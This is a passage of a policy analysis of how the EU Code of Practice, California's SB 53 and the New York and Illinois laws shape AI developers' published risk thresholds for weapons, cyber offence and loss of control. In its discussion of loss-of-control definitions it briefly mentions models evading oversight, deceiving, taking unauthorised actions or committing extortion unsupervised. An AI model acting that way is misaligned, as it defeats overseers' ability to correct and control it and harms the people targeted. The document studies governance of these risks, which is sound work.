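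The group's final report, published in June 2025, recommended an approach of "trust, but verify", in which developers manage their own risks but must be open enough for others to check on them. It did not endorse a particular bill. The report cited the example of tobacco companies, which knew that smoking caused cancer and concealed it. AI developers likewise know more than anyone else about the dangers of their models, so the group wanted that knowledge to reach policymakers and outside experts.

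Senator Scott Wiener then added the publication duties to SB 53, which until then had dealt with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. His *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, from July 2025, presents the new duties as codifying companies' voluntary commitments, including those made in Seoul. This is only partly true. SB 53 makes the Seoul promise to publish thresholds compulsory, but the promise to hold back models that are too risky binds a company only if it writes that promise into its own framework.

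Lawmakers weakened the bill again before its final vote. They removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, raised the revenue limit from $100 million to $500 million and merged a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into the definition of catastrophic risk. The audits were the bill's most direct form of verification. The final bill kept public disclosure, incident reports, whistleblower protections and penalties.

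Newsom signed this version on 29 September 2025, even though it still applied only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and a new revenue test excluded more developers. His objection to focusing on size had evidently mattered less than what the law would require of the companies it covered. Anthropic, which supported the bill, contrasted SB 53's disclosure duties with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047 in a letter to the committee.

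### The Code and SB 53 compared

The two texts differ most in how much they require of the threshold itself.

| | The Code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk areas | CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and any other systemic risk the signatory identifies | Expert-level help with CBRN weapons; cyberattacks and certain crimes by a model without human oversight; evading control |
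| Tiers | Required for the four specified risks | Optional |
| Measurability | Tiers must be measurable | No requirement |
| Unreached tier | At least one for each risk with tiers | No requirement |
| Safety margin | Required, at a size "appropriate" to the risk | No requirement |
| Decision to proceed | Only if the signatory finds the risks acceptable | The developer describes how it reviews test results and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company |
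| Who sees the document | The AI Office sees all of it; the public gets a summary where necessary | The public sees all of it, apart from redactions |

A developer can satisfy both rules with one threshold if it writes the threshold to the Code's standard. For example, a model could reach a tier when it enables people without specialist training to make a known biological weapon, as shown by supervised trials with harmless substitutes. This tier describes a measurable capability, as the Code requires. It also fits SB 53, because the harm could easily exceed California's figures and the model would be giving expert-level help. If the framework also includes a higher tier that no current model has reached, the developer can use the same wording for both rules.

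A threshold for loss of control can also serve both the Code and SB 53. Cyber thresholds need more care, because a tier that covers only help for human hackers would miss the unsupervised attacks that SB 53 covers. A developer with one tier for help to hackers and another for unsupervised attacks could cover both the Code and SB 53. Manipulation is relevant only to the Code, unless it is part of one of the acts that SB 53 lists.

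Most of the Code's further requirements, such as safeguards and forecasts for the tiers, apply after the threshold is set. METR's (2025) template framework, which marks the parts that derive from the Code, includes open-ended testing, safety margins and the promotion of a healthy risk culture. SB 53 mentions none of these, although a developer could describe them under one of its ten topics.

SB 53 is stricter than the Code in a few respects. Sharing the full framework only with the AI Office would not satisfy it, because developers must publish the document itself. They may redact it to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. The framework must also cover risks from models that the company uses internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight.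 The Code covers such models only if the company intends to place them on the EU market. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also includes extortion by a model without any hacking, which a tier for cyber offence may not cover.

A company that has to follow both sets of rules could write its tiers for the Code, add any SB 53 risks they leave out, and publish the result. This saves work and may be one reason companies use similar wording. But a company that has not signed the Code could publish a much thinner set of thresholds and still comply with SB 53.

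### New York and Illinois

Newsom described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York and Illinois have since copied its threshold clause almost word for word, along with its definition of catastrophic risk and its cutoffs for computing power and revenue.

New York's legislature had passed its own version, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. As passed, it required a "safety and security protocol" in which developers specified protections against "critical harm" and detailed their testing procedures, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes, and signed the final amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.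 The amendment replaced the protocol with a California-style framework.

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, differs from SB 53 in two ways that could matter for thresholds. First, it requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" its thresholds, while SB 53 requires only a description of how it "approaches" them. A sentence or two on each threshold might be enough in California but would be harder to defend in New York. Second, the act lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services adopt rules to implement it and consider requiring developers to submit their frameworks. The office could perhaps use its rules to define "in detail", for instance by requiring developers to name the test behind each threshold. It is much less clear that the office could set the thresholds itself,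 since the act requires developers to describe the thresholds they use.

Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which keeps California's looser wording. Its framework duty and annual independent compliance audits both begin on 1 January 2028. Developers must provide the summaries in their transparency reports in a machine-readable format, which would make it easier for researchers to collect results from many companies. Researchers would still have to work out whether two companies that report "below threshold" used similarly strict thresholds.

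Lawyers disagree about whether the states are converging. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) describes a common regulatory model, while *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an emerging patchwork. Both descriptions fit, because the laws share a threshold clause but differ in their audits, deadlines and filing duties. The common model is the better description for thresholds, but the shared clause only determines what companies must write about, so three states adopting it brings companies' thresholds no closer together than one state adopting it.

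### Can companies harmonize thresholds they write themselves?

SB 53 standardizes the topics developers must cover but lets each company write its own thresholds, which invites the objection that it cannot harmonize them. In its findings, the legislature complained that developers' reporting is not consistent enough and called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". Yet the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection states that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures.

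OpenAI and Microsoft could therefore keep their different thresholds for biological weapons, publish both and comply. The state could penalise either company for breaking its own framework, but not for having a weaker framework than the other. This puts a company with a strict threshold at a disadvantage, because it has more commitments to breach. Anthropic argued in its letter to the committee that the law would create "a level playing field" and hold all covered models to one standard. The law does set one standard for disclosure, but each developer still chooses the level of danger at which its safeguards begin.

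Supporters can reply that disclosure has to come first. The working group argued for transparency because developers hold most of the information about their models, and lawmakers who set a threshold without it would be guessing. They might set it too low and burden models that pose little danger, or too high and give official approval to a dangerous model. Published frameworks let outsiders compare the thresholds companies use, and a later law could adopt the best of them. SB 53 also requires developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards and industry best practices, so if a standards body agreed on a common threshold for cyberattacks, each large developer would have to explain publicly how it had dealt with that threshold.

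SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also makes thresholds easier to criticize, because every threshold has to relate to the same scale of harm. A critic can ask whether a model just below a company's threshold could still contribute to more than 50 deaths. If the company knew that it could, but told the public that the threshold would catch such models, that statement might be misleading. The Code sets no comparable figure for its systemic risks, though it specifies more about the form thresholds take.

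The reply is a persuasive reason to start with disclosure but a weaker reason to stop there. Thresholds can be compared only if they are precise enough, and SB 53 doesn't require precision. The law also sets out no step after disclosure. From 2027, the California Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. Those definitions determine which companies must write thresholds, but the law doesn't assign any agency to compare the thresholds.

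## Compliance documents written beside the voluntary policies

A company subject to both the Code and SB 53 can address both with a single document. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how, using a hypothetical developer, and offers text that a company can copy, with bracketed gaps to fill in. Anthropic and OpenAI later each wrote a document for regulators and kept their older voluntary policy alongside it. Each company now has two sets of thresholds, but SB 53 requires it to follow only one.

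### METR's template

METR rewrote the template as the rules changed. An early version followed the third draft of the Code. The August 2025 version followed the final text and also drew on METR's comparison of company frameworks. On 18 November, seven weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, METR published a version that also covered the California law. It marks whether each passage comes from the Code or the AI Act, from SB 53, or from none of these. Passages in the last group include example methods and industry best practices, which a signatory needs because the Code requires a "state of the art" framework.

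METR incorporated SB 53 with little restructuring. It kept the Code's order of steps, from listing risks to deciding whether to proceed, and added California's requirements, such as reports on the risks of using models internally. It could keep the Code's tiers in place because SB 53 doesn't specify what form a threshold must take.

The August version also contains sample tiers. Its cyber tier covers models that can carry out damaging attacks on their own for no more than human experts would cost. METR's test is whether the model can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a median expert eight hours. For chemical and biological weapons, METR presumes that a model has reached the tier if it performs about as well on the relevant benchmarks as Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent or Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, whose developers had already added safeguards as a precaution. If several companies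 had adopted this passage, they would have had nearly the same threshold, since similar scores would have triggered the tier at each.

METR, however, told developers that they could choose other tiers and left them to define the manipulation tier. The weapons tier refers to attacks that kill more than 100 people, so a company that copied it would have had to lower the figure to match SB 53. In November METR added that it did not believe the template was state of the art or reduced risks to acceptable levels. By METR's own account, a signatory that copied the template unchanged would probably fall short of the Code.

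### Two documents at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, thirteen days before SB 53 took effect. The company said the framework covered cyber offence, CBRN threats, and AI sabotage and loss of control, and set tiers for assessing a model's capabilities in each area. By 23 July 2026, ten days before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers, Anthropic had added harmful manipulation, which the Code requires developers to cover but SB 53 does not.

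Anthropic explained that the compliance framework would cover SB 53 and "other regulatory requirements", while the Responsible Scaling Policy would set out what the company believes best practice should be, even where that "goes beyond or otherwise differs from" the law. When it announced the third version of that policy in February 2026, Anthropic said it addresses SB 53, the Code and New York's RAISE Act through public documents such as the compliance framework.

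OpenAI gave a similar reason in its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026. It wanted its Preparedness Framework to advance the science of managing severe risks and to change with the company's practices. The Preparedness Framework could therefore define catastrophic risk differently and apply to models below the laws' compute thresholds. In its announcement, OpenAI called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach.

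Neither announcement mentions liability. The stated reasons are plausible even if liability played no part, because a company with a single document for everything would have to check each new idea about safety against several laws. The number of laws is also growing. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts among the state proposals built around published safety frameworks.

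In California, OpenAI's compliance document is the framework that SB 53 requires, so OpenAI must follow it. In the EU, it is only the public summary of a fuller Safety and Security Framework, which the AI Office uses to judge OpenAI's adherence to the Code. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with SB 53, and OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for complying with the Code.

OpenAI merged smaller duties in the same way. For each model, it writes one Safety and Security Model Report, which doubles as the "transparency report" that SB 53 requires. Its yearly review of the framework also serves both sets of rules.

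The Responsible Scaling Policy and the Preparedness Framework are voluntary, and Anthropic describes its policy that way in the opening line. SB 53 still applies to what developers say about these policies, because its ban on misleading statements is not limited to the official framework. If OpenAI falsely told the public that it had applied a safeguard under the Preparedness Framework, California could pursue it for the statement, but not simply for departing from the policy.

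### Definitions taken from the law

OpenAI's compliance document takes its descriptions of the risks largely from the two sets of rules. Its entry on cyber offence closely follows Appendix 1.4 of the *Code of Practice* (2025), including the concern with "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors". The CBRN entry also follows the Code, but OpenAI adds that it principally builds safeguards against biological and chemical threats, partly because it cannot fully study nuclear weapons outside a classified setting.

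OpenAI changed more of the entry on harmful manipulation. Its version mentions only behaviour, while the Code also covers beliefs, and its examples are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. A chatbot that spent months persuading one central banker to make a disastrous decision would clearly fit the Code's definition, which includes manipulation of powerful decision-makers, but would fit OpenAI's only on a generous reading.

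For loss of control, OpenAI combined the two sources. It took the inability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" from the Code, and added evading control and a list of crimes, including extortion, from SB 53.

OpenAI lists crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight as examples of people being unable to direct it, which is slightly awkward. Suppose a criminal tells an AI agent to extort money from a thousand firms and then leaves it to work alone. Under SB 53 this could count as a crime without meaningful human oversight, even though the agent did exactly what its user wanted. OpenAI's tiers for loss of control concern autonomy, deception and unauthorised action, so they might not cover the danger from an obedient agent that could commit the crime without deceiving anyone.

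OpenAI also took its figures for severe harm from SB 53, but it counts only deaths toward the threshold of more than 50 people, while the law also counts serious injuries. By OpenAI's figures alone, a chemical release that killed 10 people and seriously injured 500 would not qualify unless it also caused enough property damage. The omission probably has little legal effect, because OpenAI presents the figures as one example of severe harm and says elsewhere in the document that "systemic" risks include catastrophic risks as SB 53 defines them.

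The contrast with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is much larger. Under that framework, harm is severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI set this high bar so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size.

| | SB 53 | Frontier Governance Framework | Preparedness Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| People harmed | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than 50 killed | Thousands killed or gravely injured |
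| Financial damage | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss | $1 billion in property damage or loss | Hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage |
| Must come from one incident | Yes | Yes | No such condition |

An attack that killed 300 people would count as severe harm in OpenAI's compliance document but not in its voluntary policy. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, the voluntary threshold is at least 40 times the legal one for deaths and at least 200 times for money. The monetary thresholds also cover different kinds of damage. A cyberattack that halted payments across a continent might cost hundreds of billions in lost business while destroying little property, so it would fit the voluntary definition more easily than the legal one.

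If a company derived its thresholds from its definition of harm, a change this large in the definition should have changed the thresholds. A model might help someone kill 300 people well before it could help someone kill thousands. Yet OpenAI's top cyber tier in the compliance document describes nearly the same ability as the Critical level in the Preparedness Framework. This suggests that OpenAI used the figures from SB 53 to identify which kinds of risk the document addresses but made little use of them in setting its tiers. It also gives less reason to hope that a shared legal figure for harm would by itself make companies' thresholds more similar.

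### Companies with one public framework

Anthropic and OpenAI are the clear cases of companies with a compliance document separate from their voluntary policy. When the Future of Life Institute (2025) compared companies' practices with the Code in November 2025, it listed one framework each for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. All three frameworks date from before Newsom signed SB 53, so none began as a response to the final law. The comparison was also made before the law took effect, so it does not establish which document each company now relies on in California.

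The companies' legal positions also differ. Meta did not sign the Code, so it does not need a document that satisfies the Code's rules on tiers. xAI must meet the same two sets of requirements as OpenAI if it is large enough for SB 53. Google DeepMind kept developing its existing framework and updated it in April 2026.

According to METR's list, Microsoft and Amazon had also published voluntary frameworks by December 2025, while Mistral AI had not. A company without a public framework may still have one, since a signatory may have to show it only to the AI Office. Whether a company with a single public document uses it for both SB 53 and the Code depends on which text it has designated for California and which it has sent to the AI Office.

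If a company designates its voluntary policy as its SB 53 framework, California can enforce every promise in the policy. Anthropic and OpenAI avoid this risk.

### Liability and firm promises

SB 53 allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which gives every developer a reason to word its framework vaguely. A company that also has a voluntary policy can move its firm promises there, where breaking them would harm only its reputation.

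OpenAI's compliance document gives this argument some support. The company writes that it "may" seek outside experts' input and "may" run lighter tests between full assessments, and that it estimates risks "where appropriate and practicable". It uses a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence to decide whether a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI's legal department decides what changes the document needs and oversees them.

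In its compliance document, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high unless it adds safeguards that "sufficiently minimize risk". The phrase comes from its voluntary policy, the Preparedness Framework, and OpenAI promised stronger requirements for what it means in practice when it announced the 2025 version (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). The compliance document repeats the phrase, but the detailed requirements remain in the voluntary policy, as does the explicit rule that a Critical model needs safeguards while it is still in development. OpenAI also refers readers to an appendix of the voluntary policy for details of how it decides on deployment.

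But liability under SB 53 cannot be the whole explanation for vague wording, because OpenAI's voluntary policy was vague before SB 53 existed. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, called the safeguard standard for High capability "super vague". It said that it was very unclear how much assurance against misuse would be enough, and that it was impossible to judge a company's security from the principles OpenAI had listed.

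The compliance document is also stricter than the voluntary policy in at least one respect. Fortune (2025) reported that the 2025 Preparedness Framework allowed OpenAI to consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI's compliance document omits this exception from its rule against deploying a model with unacceptable risk. If OpenAI relied on the exception to release such a model, it would risk breaking its own framework in California. In this case the rules kept a loophole out of the binding text, which is the opposite of what one would expect from the argument.

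Anthropic's voluntary documents give mixed evidence too. Anthropic has set itself goals that SB 53 does not require, including publishing risk reports every three to six months that outside reviewers can examine. It can also lower those goals without breaking its California framework. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), which lists its safety goals, commits the company only to "strive to avoid" weakening a goal because it cannot meet it. A legal department might well have cut that list entirely from a binding document, so keeping the voluntary and compliance documents separate may have given the public more information but fewer commitments it can rely on.

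Defenders of the law can answer that a few enforceable promises are worth more than many unenforceable ones. Anthropic argued similarly in December 2025 that SB 53 ensures companies can't abandon their commitments "quietly" as competition grows. A company may still loosen its SB 53 framework, but it must publish and justify the change. These rules cover only the document the company has designated. Two months later, Anthropic stopped listing required controls for future models in its Responsible Scaling Policy, and because that policy was voluntary, SB 53 did not require a justification. Anthropic announced the new version publicly anyway, so a duty to publish would have changed little.

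The promises that remain are easiest to enforce when a company acts against its own recorded findings. If OpenAI's staff recorded that a model's risk was above the acceptable level and the company released it without more safeguards, it would clearly have broken its rules. An employee responsible for managing such risks could report the breach, and SB 53 would protect that employee from retaliation. A breach would be much harder to show if the staff had judged the risk acceptable on weak evidence. The maximum penalty for one violation is also small for companies this size. It is $1 million, or 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the law's $500 million minimum, and only the Attorney General can sue.

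OpenAI made the most consequential threshold decision of 2026 under its voluntary document. It declared that Astra had reached the Critical level "under our Preparedness Framework", although its compliance document already had an equivalent tier. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting that policy and had introduced monitoring that adds about 20% to its computing costs. OpenAI was making expensive commitments under the document it was free to change. This fits the liability argument, but it fits OpenAI's own explanation equally well, since a company would want to revise its working policy quickly after a security breach.

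On balance, the liability argument is right about where the detail goes but too simple about promises in general. Under the Code and SB 53, the binding documents cover more risks than the voluntary policies do. OpenAI's binding text also has a firm rule on deployment, but not enough detail for an outsider to tell when OpenAI has broken it.

California could still address this. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment guide to putting SB 53 into practice, lists how detailed the frameworks should be among the choices the state still faces. If California expected each company's framework to describe the safeguards for every threshold, a company could no longer keep those details only in its voluntary policy. It could still choose modest safeguards, but it would have to follow them or publicly justify a change.

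## Cyber and weapons thresholds before and after the rules

Most developers already had thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks before the rules applied, so these two risks are the best place to see whether the rules changed developers' thresholds. Comparing a developer's current wording with the last version it wrote before it had to comply can show this. If the same models would cross both versions, only the wording has changed. The threshold has narrowed if fewer models would cross the current version, and widened if more would.

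The EU's duties began in August 2025 and California's in January 2026, so a developer's last wording before the rules may differ between the two. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025 predate both sets of duties and were still current in November 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025). Google DeepMind published a new version of its framework between the two dates, so its wording before and after the rules is harder to compare.

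### OpenAI's weapons tiers

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework defines Tier 2 for CBRN weapons as a model that gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" with a known biological or chemical threat, meaning help that lets them create something they otherwise couldn't. The High threshold in the Preparedness Framework, as METR quotes it, is the same sentence, including the definition of a novice as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background". The only visible edit is that OpenAI dropped the quotation marks around "novice".

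OpenAI's Tier 3 repeats its earlier Critical threshold word for word. A model reaches it if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole engineering or synthesis of a biological threat without human help. Any model that would have reached High or Critical in April 2025 would reach Tier 2 or Tier 3 now, so OpenAI has renamed both thresholds without changing the capabilities they require.

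OpenAI also kept the baseline, which measures the model's help against what a novice could do with unlimited access to 2021 tools, before chatbots were in wide use. A new model that is no more helpful than its rivals can therefore still cross the threshold. The baseline is consistent with SB 53, which excludes risks from information that people can find without a foundation model. But OpenAI had written it by April 2025, three months before Senator Wiener added the framework duties to SB 53, so the match isn't evidence that the law changed anything.

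OpenAI added a column of examples, and the one for Tier 3 is stricter than the tier's definition. It describes a model that carries out every stage alone, from design and acquisition to production and deployment. Under the definition, a model that finished the engineering or synthesis by itself would qualify even if it could not deploy the result. If OpenAI's staff treated the example as the standard, Tier 3 would be harder to reach than Critical was. But OpenAI labels it only as an example, so the threshold has not changed.

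The name of the risk widened from biological and chemical threats to all of CBRN, but Tiers 2 and 3 still mention only biological and chemical ones. As worded, neither tier would cover a model that could guide a group through building a radiological device. In the Preparedness Framework, nuclear and radiological threats are a "research category", a risk that OpenAI studies without setting a threshold, and the compliance document leaves them in much the same position.

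OpenAI says it can't fully study nuclear weapons outside a classified setting. That is a weak reason to leave radiological devices out of its tiers, since they need no fissile material. The Code requires tiers for CBRN risk as a whole, not for each kind of weapon, so OpenAI may well comply. The AI Office could still ask whether tiers that leave out nuclear and radiological weapons are "appropriate".

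Tier 1 is new and covers models that are barely more helpful than a search engine, as well as models that give experts minor uplift. The Preparedness Framework has no level below High, although OpenAI used to have one. METR notes that OpenAI rated o1-preview and o1-mini "medium" because they could help experts with the operational planning of known biological threats.

Tier 1 restores that lower level but attaches no particular safeguard to it. Even a model that provides no useful information belongs in Tier 1, so no model can cross into it, and it can't serve as the unreached tier that the Code requires. Adding it turns two thresholds into three tiers, which makes the compliance document look more finely graded than the policy it came from. Microsoft separates the two kinds of model that OpenAI groups together in Tier 1, rating a model Low if it offers only public information and Medium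 if it helps a specialist develop a known weapon.

Judging by Tier 1, OpenAI seems to regard minor help to experts as acceptable without special precautions. Readers had to infer this from the Preparedness Framework.

### OpenAI's cyber tiers

Tier 2 for cyber offence is the only existing threshold that OpenAI reworded. Under the old High threshold, a model qualified if it removed "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and use of relevant software flaws. Tier 2 keeps all of this but adds the condition that the model must provide "substantial capability uplift to small organizations" by removing those bottlenecks.

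As written, this narrows the threshold. Suppose a model could automate attacks on well-defended networks, but each attempt used so much computing power that only a government agency could afford it. The model would remove a bottleneck for the agency and reach High. It would give a small criminal group little or no help, so it would arguably miss Tier 2 and stay in Tier 1 until it met the much more demanding definition of Tier 3.

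Such a model would be unusual, because automation tends to help a group of five more than an agency with thousands of staff. The practical effect is therefore probably small. The change also seems unlikely to be an attempt to match the Code, because the Code's definition of cyber offence covers help to capable attackers as well as to newcomers.

The examples for Tier 2 could make the threshold even harder to meet. OpenAI lists a model that scales up existing attacks, shows technical novelty, runs stealthy or aggressive campaigns, and operates consistently enough to spread damage or avoid discovery. The old High threshold required only one kind of automation. The effect again depends on how literally OpenAI's staff interpret the examples.

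The wording of Tier 3 matches that of Critical except for an added "the" and a hyphen. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI judged to be Critical, has therefore also reached Tier 3, the highest cyber tier in the public summary that OpenAI published in May. Under the Code's rule on unreached tiers, OpenAI now needs a fourth tier, which may already be in the fuller framework it keeps for the AI Office.

Tier 1 is new for both cyber and weapons, and it is even broader for cyber. It ranges from answering generic questions about hacking to giving "material technical assistance" to live operations that use known methods. OpenAI's examples include coordinated campaigns against several organisations. A model that helped a gang run such a campaign with known methods would be in the same tier as one that could only repeat public documentation.

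The introductions to the tiers changed more than the tiers themselves. OpenAI now calls its cyber tiers "measurable thresholds" that incorporate "risk estimates and other suitable metrics", phrases that closely follow Measure 4.1 of the Code. It also says the system "seeks to quantify" what models can do. But the tiers contain no numbers, and they don't specify how much uplift is "substantial" or how many hardened systems count as "many".

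Before the rules, Magic, a developer of coding models, set one of its cyber thresholds at the point where a model makes it at least ten times cheaper for a malicious expert to find unknown flaws or break critical infrastructure. Testers would still have to estimate the cost with and without the model, but they could compare their results with a stated figure. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published or updated fuller frameworks as the legal deadlines approached, but that these sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds.

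### Anthropic's new cyber tiers

Anthropic had no cyber threshold before the rules. Its May 2025 policy listed "Cyber Operations", the ability to significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks, as a capability to investigate. The company said that the threshold and the safeguards were "not clear at present", and that stronger protections might be unnecessary by the time models had the capability, for instance because the same skills help defenders.

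Seven months later, Anthropic's compliance framework had tiers for cyber offence, but its voluntary policy did not. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* page lists thresholds in the voluntary policy for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. It lists cyber offence only under the compliance framework.

Anthropic declined to set a cyberattack threshold in May, but by December it had defined tiers in the document it wrote for regulators. This is the strongest sign in either risk area that the rules created a threshold. Both the EU Code of Practice and SB 53 cover cyberattacks, so Anthropic could no longer leave its threshold undefined.

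Anthropic's announcement does not include the wording of the new tiers, so it does not show how much they demand. Anthropic describes much of the framework as "an evolution of practices we've followed for years", and a tier that only put existing tests into writing would change less than one that forced the company to add safeguards. Even so, an employee or regulator can now compare a test result with a stated level, which the May 2025 policy did not provide.

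The industry had agreed for some time that cyber risk mattered. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an association of leading developers, notes that every member's framework names advanced cyber threats as a key risk. It was the Forum's first report on applying the frameworks to a single type of risk. Anthropic's voluntary policy named cyber threats as a key risk but set no threshold for them, so developers can agree that a risk is important and still disagree completely about when it becomes too great.

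Anthropic started with two weapons thresholds, both of which applied to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. CBRN-3 covered significantly helping people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to create or obtain a weapon and deploy it. CBRN-4 covered substantial uplift to the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states with expert teams.

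Anthropic's compliance framework also assesses chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its voluntary thresholds now cover only chemical and biological weapons, so the rules seem to have preserved some coverage here that Anthropic otherwise dropped. OpenAI's documents differ in the same way, except that its compliance document includes nuclear and radiological threats in the heading but omits them from the two higher tiers.

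Anthropic has also reworded its upper voluntary threshold, now called CB-2, which appears to descend from CBRN-4. *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, published by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in companies' terms, compares two versions of the threshold. The earlier version concerned help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". The later one, in the May 2026 version of the policy, is met only if a model could functionally replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new biological or chemical weapon. Anthropic calls this change a clarification.

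The change seems to narrow the threshold, so that fewer models would cross it. For example, a model might cut an expert team's work on a new weapon from five years to two but still depend on the team's leading scientist for the hardest problems. Such a model would help the team a great deal without replacing anyone. Calling the change a "clarification" would be accurate if Anthropic had been applying the stricter reading all along, which outsiders can't check. Either way, the rules did not require the change, which Anthropic made in its voluntary policy.

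### Google DeepMind's unchanged levels and one addition

Google DeepMind has not written a separate compliance document, so any effect of the rules should appear in its Frontier Safety Framework. The September 2025 version came out a week before Governor Newsom signed SB 53, and the April 2026 version is the first since the law took effect. The critical levels for weapons and cyberattacks are worded the same in both.

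A model reaches Google DeepMind's weapons level, "CBRN uplift level 1", when it helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" in the company's reference scenarios. It reaches the cyber level when it provides "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to add expected harm at the same scale in those scenarios. Google DeepMind measures the added harm against a world without generative AI, a baseline close to OpenAI's.

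This comparison can't rule out an earlier effect of the Code. The last version of Google DeepMind's framework before the EU duties began dates from February 2025, and any changes the company made to suit the Code's final text would already be in the September version. The company clearly had the Code in mind by then. In September it promised to review whether the framework was appropriate for managing "systemic risk", the Code's term, though in April it replaced that term with "significant and severe risk".

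The April version adds a weapons threshold below the critical one, called the Tracked Capability Level. It covers a model that helps the same actors and creates a material risk of attacks causing "significant but not severe harm". A model that reaches this level needs an assessment of its remaining risk before a full public release, whereas the September version required nothing special below the critical level. The framework will therefore subject more models to some scrutiny for weapons risks.

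SB 53 may be part of the reason. Its threshold for catastrophic harm is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, far below the thousands that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls severe. If Google DeepMind means the same by "severe" as OpenAI does, its critical level would not cover many attacks that SB 53 counts as catastrophic, but its tracked level would cover some of them. This is a guess about motive, because Google DeepMind gives no casualty figure for either level.

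The lack of a figure weakens the threshold, whatever the reason for it. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), by a member of GovAI's staff, welcomes the tracked levels as good practice but points out that the two weapons levels differ only in the words "significant" and "severe", which the company never distinguishes in practical terms. An attack that killed 60 people could count as either, yet only the critical level requires Google DeepMind to write a safety case, a structured argument that it has made the risk acceptable.

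Google DeepMind has no tracked level for cyber, though it says it may add levels for more risks. Its single cyber threshold is enough for SB 53 and will be enough for the Code until a model reaches it. For both misuse risks, the company also raised the security it recommends for a model's files at the critical level, adding measures against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. This change does not affect the capabilities that trigger the critical level.

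### Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and xAI

Microsoft, Amazon and Meta had all published frameworks by March 2025, according to METR's survey that month. METR quoted their thresholds again in December 2025, about three weeks before SB 53 took effect. Those quotations are the baseline for judging any changes the companies made to the wording after the Californian duties began.

Microsoft had the least to rewrite, because its four grades for weapons and for cyberattacks already fit the structure set out in the Code, as long as no model has reached the top grade. For cyber, a model is High if it gives someone of low to medium skill meaningful help with highly destructive attacks. It is Critical if it gives that help to a low-skilled person exploiting major flaws, or lets a well-resourced expert carry out new strategies against hardened targets. The Code's measurability criterion is harder to meet,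 because Microsoft prefers qualitative thresholds for the "important flexibility" they offer while the field is young. A company could meet it by naming a test for each grade, without changing the grade's wording.

Amazon has one threshold per risk. A model crosses the weapons threshold when its interactive, expert-level instruction would let a non-specialist "reliably produce and deploy" a weapon. It crosses the cyber threshold when a person with undergraduate-level knowledge of hacking could use it to discover valuable new flaws and automate attacks on them. Having a single threshold for a risk, as Google DeepMind also does for cyber, is enough for SB 53 but satisfies the Code only until a model crosses it.

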